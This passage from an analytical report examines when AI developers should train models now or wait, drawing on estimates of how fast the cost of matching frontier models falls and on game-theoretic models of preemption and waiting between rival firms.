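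The table has two other limitations. The formula assumes that a model finished late earns as much as an equally capable model that has been on sale all along. This overstates the late model's earnings, because customers take weeks to move even to a better model and have little reason to move to one that only equals what they already use, unless it is cheaper. The data also cover buyers who find switching unusually easy. Large companies with negotiated contracts move more slowly, so their suppliers' revenue should fade more slowly.

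The two rates are also linked. Better training methods make old capabilities cheaper to reproduce and help rivals release better models that take customers away. If research speeds up, c and δ will probably rise together, so a table like this one is risky if it combines a high catch-up rate from one period with a decay rate from another.

When the multiple is below one, a developer's choice is to train now or never, and for a weak developer never may be better. At the headline rate, a model has to earn profit at an annual rate of 3.3 times its cost to break even. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a frontier version costing $100 million to $1 billion to train needs annualised revenue of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay its training run, which few followers could hope to reach.

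Leading developers can recover their spending over more than one version. They can make several versions from one pretrained base, and they carry data, methods and infrastructure into the next generation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-forward capability loses only 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, based on how fast rivals close the gap after a release puts a developer ahead. No developer discloses how its spending divides between individual versions and carried-forward capability, so outsiders can't tell which rate of loss matters more for a given project.

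### Starting small and committing later

Besides building or waiting, the developer can spend a little now to be better prepared later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this third choice for a company that wants to use AI in its business. That setting differs from training a model, but part of the logic still applies.

The company can install a full system now, run a small pilot, or do nothing for one period. A full system starts earning money at once, but the company can't recover the cost, and the system benefits from only part of the later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing but makes the company better at using AI. After a pilot or a period of waiting, the company sees how good AI has become and decides whether to install the full system.

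In one of Tewari's examples, the full system costs 2 units and the pilot costs 0.12. The company expects AI to improve from level 1 to level 1.8. If an installed system would capture 20 percent of that improvement, building now loses 0.10 units, waiting is worth 0.01 and the pilot is worth 0.12. If the system would capture 80 percent, building now is worth 0.36, more than either alternative.

Faster progress can therefore make a company less willing to commit today, even though it makes AI more valuable. The company gets the full benefit of better AI if it buys later, but only a fraction if it has already bought. More uncertainty about progress also makes committing today less attractive, because it raises the value of waiting and of the pilot without changing the value of building now. A company that waits or runs the pilot can still decline to install the system if AI improves less than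 expected.

The pilot does well in this example partly because Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI companies, assumes that it makes the company 50 percent more capable for only 6 percent of the cost of the full system. If the pilot cost more than about 11 percent of the full system and the other figures stayed the same, waiting without a pilot would be better. Tewari presents the numbers as illustrations and doesn't claim that real pilots are this productive. A pilot isn't worth much if it produces an impressive demonstration but teaches the company nothing it can use later.

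For a developer, the equivalent of a pilot is training small models before paying for a large one. The team learns how to prepare data, recover from hardware failures and tell a promising method from a useless one. This experience takes time to acquire, and a developer that has waited for cheap compute but has never run a large training job may waste much of what it saved. That is a better argument for starting early than the fact that the knowledge outlasts any single model. In the formula for the hurdle multiple, slower decay raises the hurdle, because a developer can wait until next year to buy an asset that will still be valuable then.

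The full-commitment part of Tewari's model applies less well to AI, because developers can add many later improvements to a finished AI model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This strengthens the case for a large training run now.

The company in Tewari's analysis also knows in advance exactly how much a pilot will teach it, and it faces only one later decision. Real developers have neither advantage, and they can easily fall into a habit of running small experiments. Tewari suggests deciding beforehand which result would lead to full commitment and which would end the project. A follower whose costs are falling faster than its prospective revenue could use the build rule for this, and commit when the model it can train would earn (r + c) times its cost each year.

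## How fast does the cost of matching a frontier model fall?

For an ordinary developer, the case for waiting depends on whether the cost of matching a model falls by a factor closer to 3 or to 16 each year. Published estimates range from about 2 to 60. Some of the disagreement comes from limited data, but much of it arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" for several different quantities.

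### Why the cost falls

A follower that waits a year gets more computing for its money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts chip improvement at about 1.3-fold a year, so better hardware alone would reduce the cost of a $400 million training run to about $310 million. That is a long-run trend, and chip rental prices can rise instead during a shortage like the one in 2026.

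The follower also needs less computing power, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data. This is usually called algorithmic progress, which is misleading because data may account for most of it. Developers once trained on raw web pages but now use heavily filtered text, some of it generated by other models.

Finally, the follower can learn from the leader. It can read what the leader publishes, hire people who worked on the project, and train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation).

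These savings multiply, but estimates based on released models can't separate better methods from copying, because developers rarely disclose how much they copied. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that cheap computing can't replace skilled researchers.

### Estimates from past models

The first measurements came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu showed that such rates could vary about tenfold depending on the target score. Progress looks slow if the target is easy, because early programs could reach it with only a little more computing than later ones.

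The best-known estimate for language models is a 3-fold fall each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made this estimate in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, and with updated data the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Anson Ho, the first author, listed further problems in a February 2026 guide for Epoch AI. The statistical model assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any one date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The 3-fold figure is best treated as a historical estimate, since its data end before most of the models that a follower would now want to match.

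*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses newer models and arrives at 6-fold a year. Ho and colleagues began by working out how much capability a developer gains from extra compute when its methods stay the same. They did this by comparing larger and smaller models from the same family, and found that multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on their scale. They then measured how much frontier models had improved beyond what their extra compute could explain, which came to 0.297 points a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

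e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The capability scale draws on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but the figure of 0.168 comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Llama 2 implies that compute requirements fall 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from no progress to a 50-fold fall a year.

Even a precise version of this estimate would measure only how fast the best developers' methods improve, and a follower may be able to cut its costs faster than that.

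### Catching up with a model that already exists

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, directly measured how fast the compute needed to match earlier models falls. MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of about ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it took the first model in its data to reach that level, and then every later model that got there with less compute than any before it. It fitted a line through those models to estimate that rate.

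MIRI fitted twelve such lines to models released between 2023 and 2025. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels MIRI trusted most falls 57-fold a year, which MIRI rounded to 60.

The individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest is based on six models released within seven months. The first is Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute, but the line stays very steep without it. Leaving out the steepest line would lower MIRI's weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, according to this report's calculation from MIRI's published slopes, but the median would stay at about 16-fold. Several other lines are based on only two or three models, though MIRI gave no weight to those with two.

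The method also has biases that more data wouldn't fix. Newer developers may train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, which improves their scores without much extra training but makes them more expensive to run.

In one of its own checks, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored better with about a tenth of the training compute, which amounts to a roughly 40-fold fall per year in the compute needed. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per word and wrote far more words. A follower that chose the newer recipe would have saved on training, then spent some of that saving on running the model.

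Overall, MIRI judges that compute requirements fall about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Ho and colleagues tried almost the same method in an appendix and got a median of about 10-fold, with lines from 2-fold to 400-fold. They considered this method less reliable than their main approach, but it measures what matters to a follower. The medians of 10-fold and 16-fold are also closer than the spread of the lines would suggest.

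The cost of matching a known result should fall faster than the cost of advancing the frontier, because the follower can skip much of the leader's search for methods and knows from the start that the goal is achievable. The leader may also have rushed and trained its model wastefully, in which case part of the follower's saving comes from training more carefully.

Distillation can save even more, with no wait for better chips or algorithms. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took only 3 percent as much computing to train, a saving of more than 30-fold.

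The 3 percent excludes the training of BERT itself. That is appropriate for a follower, because somebody else has already trained the larger model, but it would be a serious omission in a study of how much computing society needs to produce a given capability. Distillation helps a developer match an existing model but doesn't by itself take anyone beyond the best one, so it has a strong access effect and little performance effect. It also depends on the leader letting others use its model.

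Nobody knows how much of the measured catch-up comes from distillation. When Ho and colleagues added known distilled models to their main analysis, the estimate fell from 6-fold to 5-fold a year, which suggests that distillation isn't the main cause of that result. But developers don't always disclose distillation, so some of the models counted as undistilled may have been distilled too.

### Gains that appear only with large compute

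Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute on a small training run as on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

Ho's 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, researchers removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference.

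Together, the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network many language models used before 2017. (Nearly all current ones use a design called the Transformer.) The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then included other people's estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of cutting text into pieces, and networks that activate only some of their parts at a time. That brought the total gain to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

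They found much of the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. If that trend continues up to 2023 compute levels, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient. Developers also learned in 2022 to use more data relative to model size, which multiplied efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale. All the other changes contributed 2.6-fold. Together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate.

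This reconstruction relies on a large extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, and the 2023 level is about 100,000 times higher. Epoch AI notes that the dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data and left out everything after pretraining.

The finding about small models doesn't depend on such a long extrapolation, and it matters more to a follower with little compute. At about 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain over a decade, compared with 32-fold from better hardware over ten years of Moore's law. A developer that can afford only small training runs should therefore expect to save much less than the headline rates suggest.

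A follower with a large budget can't repeat the biggest saving in the historical record, the switch to the Transformer, because the frontier model it wants to match is already one. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading the record can be with an imaginary series of ever larger Transformers, all built the same way. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A follower waiting for a cheaper way to match a model from 2026 can count only on what researchers discover after 2026 and on what it can copy.

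Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that people have exaggerated the pace of algorithmic progress in language models. Excluding the Transformer and the 2022 correction, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 total less than 10-fold, or about 30 percent a year. Engineers also tune their software to use chips more fully, but these gains are limited because no chip can be more than 100 percent busy.

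Byrnes also suspects that some insiders count the same gain twice. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year. If a company buys more chips, the larger cluster might sit idle more of the time until engineers fix the problem. The company might then count the fix as algorithmic progress, although it only restored the earlier efficiency. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei meant and has never trained a large language model, so his view should carry limited weight against that of the head of a company that trains them constantly.

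Byrnes's most useful evidence is the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the model in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes roughly divides the total into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning methods and 2.5 for software tuning. This is only one case, but it concerns what a small developer would pay, and the yearly rate is far below MIRI's.

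However, growing training runs can't fully explain recent progress. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data a more likely cause. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He said Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those training runs are still enormous, so methods that work best at scale could have helped.

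Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high. All the catch-up estimates depend on such figures. If outsiders overestimate the leader's compute but have accurate numbers for the follower, they will overstate how much less compute the follower needed.

The switch to Transformers can't explain MIRI's 16-fold median either, because it happened years before the models in MIRI's data. Better data, reasoning and distillation are more plausible causes, and a follower can copy at least some of them. So the case for rapid catch-up is stronger for recent models than the record since 2012 suggests.

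### The price of using a model

Many of the most dramatic figures about falling AI costs measure the price of using a finished model, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of training one.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three sets of test questions on models available between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed by the lowest listed price, so the cost reflects how long a model reasons as well as its price per word. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

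Part of that decline comes from competition between sellers. To remove it, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins. They then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3-fold a year. This matches the 3-fold estimate for pretraining only by coincidence, since the two figures cover different costs and different years. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the 3-fold fall in the cost of using a model, because developers keep making better small versions of their best models.

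Later data show a faster decline. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the price of a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The price of a particular level of performance can fall much faster. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), answering a difficult science question at 75 percent accuracy cost 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. The average rate would have produced a drop of less than 50-fold over the same period.

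The decline may not continue at this pace. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that models can shrink only so far before they become too small for the task. Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

A developer shouldn't use the 13-fold figure as its catch-up rate c. A company can make a model cheaper to use by distilling it into a smaller one, but somebody still has to train the original. A developer can also cut its training costs and end up with a model that is more expensive to use, as happened with the two Qwen models.

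Falling prices are mostly bad for a follower that wants to sell access to its model. If it waits a year to match today's best model, it may have to compete with sellers who offer the same ability for a thirteenth of today's price. Its own running costs will have fallen too, but not necessarily by as much. The same decline gives a company that only wants to use AI a good reason to let others do the training.

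The efficiency of running models also matters for forecasts of how much AI could speed up AI research, since a given stock of chips can run more automated researchers if each one needs less computing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled the open-weight price data with three estimates based on training, and estimated that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Uncertainty about this rate was found to matter more to the forecast than all the other inputs combined.

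### Choosing a rate

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI guide is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate is more an informed judgement than a measurement, because it includes post-training, for which there is almost no public data. It seems a reasonable central estimate for a well-funded follower that wants to match a recent frontier model. MIRI's median is somewhat higher, but the known biases in its method mostly push that estimate upwards.

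Chips also improve 1.3-fold a year, so the follower's computing bill would fall 13-fold, which happens to equal Roodman's figure for the price of use. The formula from the previous section then gives a hurdle multiple of 1.7 to 2.2 if the market grows as fast as the large developers' revenue.

But suppose computing makes up only 60 percent of the project's cost, and the remaining 40 percent, mostly salaries, doesn't get any cheaper. The total cost then falls at 60 percent of the previous continuous rate at first, and more slowly after that. The hurdle multiple drops to between 1.0 and 1.4, which leaves a weak case for waiting. The true figure probably lies between the two calculations, since a follower that copies the leader's methods needs fewer experiments and fewer researchers to run them. Both sets of multiples are this report's own calculations.

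The table lists the main estimates and the purposes they suit.

| Fall per year | What becomes cheaper | What the rate is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Computing, through better chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Converting savings in compute into savings in dollars |
| 2.1-fold | Pretraining at large scale, 2012–2023, reconstructed from experiments (Gundlach and colleagues) | Checking the historical estimate; too high for small training runs |
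| 2.5-fold | Matching GPT-2, in dollars, 2019–2026 (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*) | A small developer copying an old, small model |
| 2.5-fold | Running models, after removing hardware gains (Tadepalli) | Forecasting how far AI could speed up AI research |
| 3-fold | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | History, and a cautious low case for followers |
| 6-fold | Training compute, judged by progress at the frontier (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | Estimating how fast leaders' methods improve |
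| 10-fold | All training compute, as a best guess (Epoch AI) | A central case for matching a recent frontier model |
| 16-fold to 60-fold | Training compute needed to match a benchmark score (MIRI) | A high case, especially where distillation is possible |
| 5-fold to 13-fold | Using a model of fixed ability (Gundlach and colleagues; Roodman) | Deciding when to buy access, and how fast the price of an old capability will fall |

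## When does the threat of a rival make waiting irrational?

A developer whose costs fall 10-fold a year may be right to wait, but the build rule behind this answer assumes that no rival enters the market in the meantime. If one does, the developer that waited has to share the customers.

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s as a game of timing. Two firms can each pay once to enter a market, and the price of entry falls the longer they wait. The outcome depends heavily on whether a firm can change its plans after seeing what the other does.

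### Dates fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two firms that learn of a cheaper way to make their product. The first to adopt it gains at the other's expense, but adopting it quickly raises the cost of adjusting the rest of the business. Each firm chooses its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. Reinganum looked for a pair of dates that neither firm would want to change, given the other's choice.

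In such a pair, the dates differ even if the firms are identical. Once one firm has chosen an early date, the other has less to gain from adopting, so it prefers to wait for a lower cost. The early firm also earns more, so the late firm would like to swap places and would try to if it had not committed to its date.

Some firms do commit like this. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026), which also assumes fixed dates, gives the example of manufacturers that book maintenance shutdowns, crews and parts in advance. In AI, the assumption suits construction better than training or release. A developer surprised by a rival can bring forward a launch, but if it has no data centre, it can't get one in a few weeks.

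### When each firm can react

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can watch each other and enter at any moment. Suppose the best date for a first mover is a year from now. A firm that expects its rival to enter on that date would rather enter a day earlier and be first. The rival, expecting this, would enter a day before that, and so on.

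Entering early to stay ahead of a rival is called preemption. The earlier a firm enters, the more entry costs, so being first becomes less attractive. The two firms stop trying to enter before each other when leading and following are equally profitable. This is called rent equalisation, where a rent is profit beyond the minimum that would persuade a firm to enter.

The second firm doesn't invest immediately after the first. It would have to share the income, and its share wouldn't yet justify the cost. It also can't scare the leader away, since the leader has already spent the money. Steg (2018), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, points out that this is why a first mover can keep others out for a while.

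### A worked example

In an example constructed for this report, entry costs 10 units today (a unit might be $100 million) and the interest rate r is 0.1. A firm earns 4 units a year while alone in the market and 2 when it shares the market. The cost of entry falls by a factor of three each year, so c is about 1.1.

Under the build rule, the follower enters after 1.63 years, when entry costs 1.67 units and the follower's income of 2 first equals (r + c) times that cost. A first mover with no fear of being overtaken would apply the same rule to an income of 4 and enter after 1.00 year, at a cost of 3.34 units. The firms would also choose these two dates under Reinganum's assumption.

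If the firms can react, the first entry moves forward to the date t at which leading and following pay the same. With T as the follower's date, t solves

(4/r) × (e^(−rt) − e^(−rT)) = 10 × (e^(−(r+c)t) − e^(−(r+c)T)).

The left side is the leader's income from its time alone, and the right side is the extra amount it pays for entering early, both in today's money. They are equal at t = 0.50 years, when each is about 4.05 units. Entering at that time costs the leader 5.75 units, more than three times what the follower will pay.

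The table repeats the calculation for faster falls in cost.

| Cost of entry falls by | First entry, no threat | First entry, with preemption | Second entry | Lead, no threat | Lead, with preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.00 year | 0.50 years | 1.63 years | 7.6 months | 13.5 months |
| 10 times a year | 0.78 years | 0.54 years | 1.08 years | 3.6 months | 6.5 months |
| 16 times a year | 0.71 years | 0.51 years | 0.96 years | 3.0 months | 5.4 months |

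Preemption makes the lead longer, because the leader enters earlier while the follower's entry date stays the same. That date depends only on the follower's own income and the cost of entry. Entering early costs the leader as much as the extra time without a rival is worth.

When catching up is cheaper, the lead shrinks from 13.5 months to 5.4, but the date of the first entry hardly changes. Entry gets cheaper sooner, which encourages a firm to go early, but the follower also arrives sooner, which reduces the reward for going first. In this example the two effects almost cancel.

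The race costs the firms little. With costs falling 3-fold a year, an unthreatened leader would make a total profit of 16.2 units in today's money. Preemption reduces this to 15.6, the same profit the follower makes with or without preemption. Waiting for the ideal date is irrational, but a firm that does so and loses the race gives up only about 4 percent of the profit it hoped for.

The example also assumes that the rivals are equally capable. If the weaker firm's entry costs are 25 percent higher, the stronger firm can wait until 0.87 years before the weaker one becomes a threat. If they are about a third higher, the threat disappears and the stronger firm enters at its ideal date. A leader in AI should therefore worry much more about its closest competitor than the number of companies trying to catch up.

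Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, report that when firms' costs differ, a high-cost firm can even become more valuable when its own costs rise. This is probably because a weaker rival is less threatening, so the stronger firm waits longer to invest and the weaker one keeps its existing profits for longer.

The example also assumes two firms and constant profits. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the equal payoffs of leader and follower don't carry over to markets with more than two firms, and several companies compete at the AI frontier. If a model loses value faster than its cost falls, a developer has no reason to delay even without a rival, so the threat of one doesn't make it build sooner.

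### How much of the option to wait survives?

Uncertainty about future profits gives a firm with no rival a reason to wait, and the presence of a rival weakens that reason. Huisman and colleagues describe a market in which entry always costs 100, demand rises and falls unpredictably, and each firm enters when demand reaches a certain level. In their numerical example, the interest rate is 5 percent, and demand grows by an average of 1.5 percent a year with a volatility of 10 percent.

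The follower waits until demand reaches 12.32. According to a calculation from the same figures, a first mover that faced no threat of preemption would enter at about 8.2, when the project is worth 1.42 times its cost after allowing for the follower's later arrival. Preemption lowers the first entry to 6.26, when the project is worth 1.16 times its cost, which removes more than half of the safety margin but not all of it.

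Mason and Weeds (2003) found that the threat of preemption by a rival may eliminate the option value that irreversibility and uncertainty give to waiting. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999) finds that a firm may even be right to invest when the project's net present value is negative, presumably because it would lose existing business to its rival if it stayed out.

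In the model of Huisman and colleagues, both firms can also enter at once by accident. Suppose demand is already at 8 when the two firms first have the chance to enter. Leading is then worth 39.05, following 27.95, and entering together only 14.29. Each firm wants to lead and neither has a reason to give way, so in equilibrium each enters with a probability of 0.45 in each round. If neither enters, they immediately try again. One firm ends up leading 72 percent of the time, and both enter at once the other 28 percent.

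Earlier economists avoided this problem by assuming that a coin toss picks the leader. Huisman and colleagues doubt that firms could arrange something similar, even if allowed to talk. No firm would volunteer to follow without being paid, and once the leader has entered, it has no reason to keep a promise to pay.

### When both firms hold back

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from being first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date without a binding agreement.

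For waiting together to beat racing, the firms must have something to lose. Suppose each firm in the worked example already earns 1 unit a year from an older product and loses that income when its rival enters. With costs falling 3-fold a year, a race that starts after six months is still possible, and it gives each firm a total profit of about 16.1 units. The firms could instead both wait 2.26 years and enter together, for a total profit of 17.3 units each.

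A firm that stopped waiting before its rival, at the best possible moment, would make 17.2 units. This is only slightly less than it gets by waiting, so neither firm has a reason to move first. If the old product earned less than about 0.92 units a year, moving first would be more profitable than waiting, and the firms would race. Waiting also depends on trust, because a firm that expects its rival to move early should move before it does.

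Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that uncertainty makes this kind of joint waiting more likely. In her model, two firms can each start a research project to win a single patent, whose value changes unpredictably. Each active project has a constant chance of a breakthrough at any moment, and the first firm to make one gets the patent.

The firm that starts first searches alone for a while. But its start makes waiting riskier for the other firm, which may then start sooner than it otherwise would. The first firm therefore decides when the patent race begins, and both firms may prefer to delay it. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay together at a moderate pace until one tries to break away near the end.

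When the firms do hold back, they wait until the patent is worth up to twice what a single firm would require, because each expects to face a competitor from the start. Rivalry here delays investment longer than uncertainty alone would justify, and then causes a sudden burst of research.

Joint waiting is more likely in Weeds's model if the patent's value is volatile, interest rates are high, or breakthroughs are slow to arrive. When breakthroughs come quickly, a head start is worth a lot and the firms race. In the extreme case, the first firm invests as soon as it expects to break even, which entirely removes the option to wait.

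A winner-takes-all patent poorly describes the AI model market, where several developers sell similar products. But the period of waiting before the race seems relevant to any costly new line of research that would force every competitor to respond once one of them started.

### When it is better to be second

In all the cases so far, a firm would gladly be first if it could choose its date. But if following pays more than leading, each firm wants the product to exist and hopes the other will go first.

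This is called a war of attrition. The textbook case is a market that has become too small for two firms. Both lose money every month they stay, and whichever outlasts the other will have a profitable business. Each firm therefore hopes its rival will move first, whereas a firm that waits in a preemption game fears that its rival will.

One reason to want to be second is that a firm can learn whether customers want the product by watching the first mover. Stańczak and Struski summarise a 2000 model by the economist Heidrun Hoppe in which a preemption game turns into a waiting game as adoption becomes less likely to be profitable.

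Even a small chance that the product will fail can be enough to make following better than leading. Suppose the product in the worked example might be worthless, and the first entry immediately reveals whether it is. Once the chance of failure exceeds about 18 percent, following is better at every date, whether costs fall 3-fold or 16-fold a year.

The advantage of going first can outweigh the information gained by waiting. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models a market in which the first investor gets a permanently higher market share and the second gets to see the first's results. Depending on which benefit is larger, the outcome can be a race to invest or a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to go first. A developer that expects to keep the customers it wins may therefore accept a risk that would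 make others wait.

The follower may also be able to copy the leader. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) changes one assumption in a standard model of two firms entering a market, so that the second firm pays less to enter. If the discount is large, both firms delay, and they can wait much longer than would be best for them jointly.

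In the worked example, a copying discount of about 18 percent, on top of the general fall in costs, is enough to end the race. A 10 percent discount only weakens it. With costs falling 3-fold a year, the 10 percent discount delays the first entry from 0.50 to 0.64 years and shortens the lead from 13.5 to 10.7 months.

Now suppose that copying halves the cost. Neither firm wants to lead, but after 1.63 years further waiting becomes expensive. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm then enters at random, at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between entering and waiting. That rate is

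(how fast the value of leading falls) ÷ (value of following − value of leading).

The chance that a firm enters at any given moment starts at zero and rises as delay becomes more costly. After 2.1 years, there is still an even chance that nobody has entered, whereas in the original race a firm was certain to enter after six months. Once one firm enters, the other follows immediately, so the leader gets no time alone. Each firm's expected profit is 15.6 units, the same as without copying, because the delay cancels out the savings from copying.

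Copying takes time, so a leader would have some lead in practice. But if every developer waited to copy someone else, there would be nothing to copy.

### Products that improve while firms wait

A late entrant may also have a better product. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) assumes that a technology improves steadily and that each firm can bring it to market once, at whatever quality it has reached by then.

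Some markets of this kind still produce a race. In others, one firm enters early with a basic product while the other keeps developing the technology until it can sell something much better. The early firm has the market to itself for a while, but the later one makes more money overall. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium.

The early firm doesn't have to rush, because its rival is happy to be second. It can enter on the date that suits it best and keep all the profit it earns while it is alone in the market. It would still prefer to be the follower, but it can't be unless another firm enters first.

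In one example, whether the second firm waits or races depends on how much customers differ. If some will pay a lot for quality and others very little, the two firms can serve different groups without competing hard on price, so the second firm has a good reason to wait. If customers all want much the same thing, the firms race. AI customers seem fairly diverse, since programmers abandon an old model much faster than people who use one for role-play do.

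Dutta and colleagues argue that an established company may well release a new product before a newcomer does, even though the product would take sales from its old one. Because of those lost sales, the established company's best date for an early entry is later than the newcomer's. The newcomer can therefore let its own best date pass, which shows that it intends to wait until it can offer higher quality, and leave the established company to enter first.

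This theory applies only partly to AI, because it assumes each firm can enter only once. AI developers release new models every few months, so an early entrant can use its earnings to improve on its first product. This removes much of the advantage of entering late. The theory fits better for decisions that are hard to repeat, such as designing a data centre around one generation of chips.

Huisman and Kort's *Strategic Technology Adoption Taking into Account Future Technological Improvements* models two firms that can adopt today's technology or wait for a better one that will arrive at an unknown time. If the better technology is unlikely to arrive soon, the firms race to adopt the current one. As an early arrival becomes more likely, the firms still race to be first, but the second waits for the new technology. At a higher probability, the second firm ends up better off than the first,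 and the race becomes a war of attrition. When the new technology is almost certain to arrive soon, both firms wait for it.

### A standoff that turns into a race

Most of these models produce either a race or a war of attrition, depending on fixed features of the market. In *Quick or Persistent?*, Steg and Thijssen (2018) built a model in which the same two firms can face both.

Two firms share a market in which competition has driven profits to zero. Either can pay to move to a new market, which would give each firm a monopoly. The profitability of both markets changes at random. When the new market is much more attractive, each firm tries to get there first. When the new market is worth moving to but a monopoly in the old one would be better, each waits for the other to leave. When the new market is too poor to justify the cost, neither moves.

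A firm waiting for its rival to leave doesn't know whether conditions will change and start a race, possibly when moving isn't very profitable. That risk makes it willing to move earlier than it otherwise would. A war of attrition can also end before either firm has moved, and the race that follows then determines which firm moves.

Dai and colleagues found a similar mixture when the copying discount is moderate. When demand is middling, the firms race, because the leader can expect a monopoly for some time before the follower enters. When demand is higher, the follower would enter almost at once, so no firm wants to lead. Higher demand can therefore make firms more hesitant to go first, the opposite of what the single-firm theory predicts.

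For AI, this means that a period of waiting is weak evidence that developers will keep waiting. Two companies might each wait for the other to find out whether customers will pay for an expensive new type of model, then both rush to build it when one large customer signs a contract.

### What to look for

Outsiders can observe, at least roughly, the facts that determine whether two developers will race or wait. The figures below again use the worked example, in which costs fall 3-fold a year. They count only the firms' own profits and leave out any risk of catastrophe.

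- The first mover's reward is what it earns before anyone matches it. If a firm alone in the market earned 3 units a year instead of 4, the first entry would come after 0.94 years instead of 0.50. At about 5.7 units, somebody would enter immediately. The best evidence is how much revenue and pricing power a developer gains while its model has no equal.
- The follower's share depends on whether customers switch once they have a choice. If the leader kept three quarters of the shared income for good, somebody would enter immediately. Long contracts and products built around one developer's model make this more likely.
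- The cost of imitation matters most when it falls below what the leader would pay on the same date, and a discount of about 18 percent is enough to end the race. A leader that restricts access to its model makes copying harder, which protects its reward and gives both the leader and its rivals a stronger reason to race.
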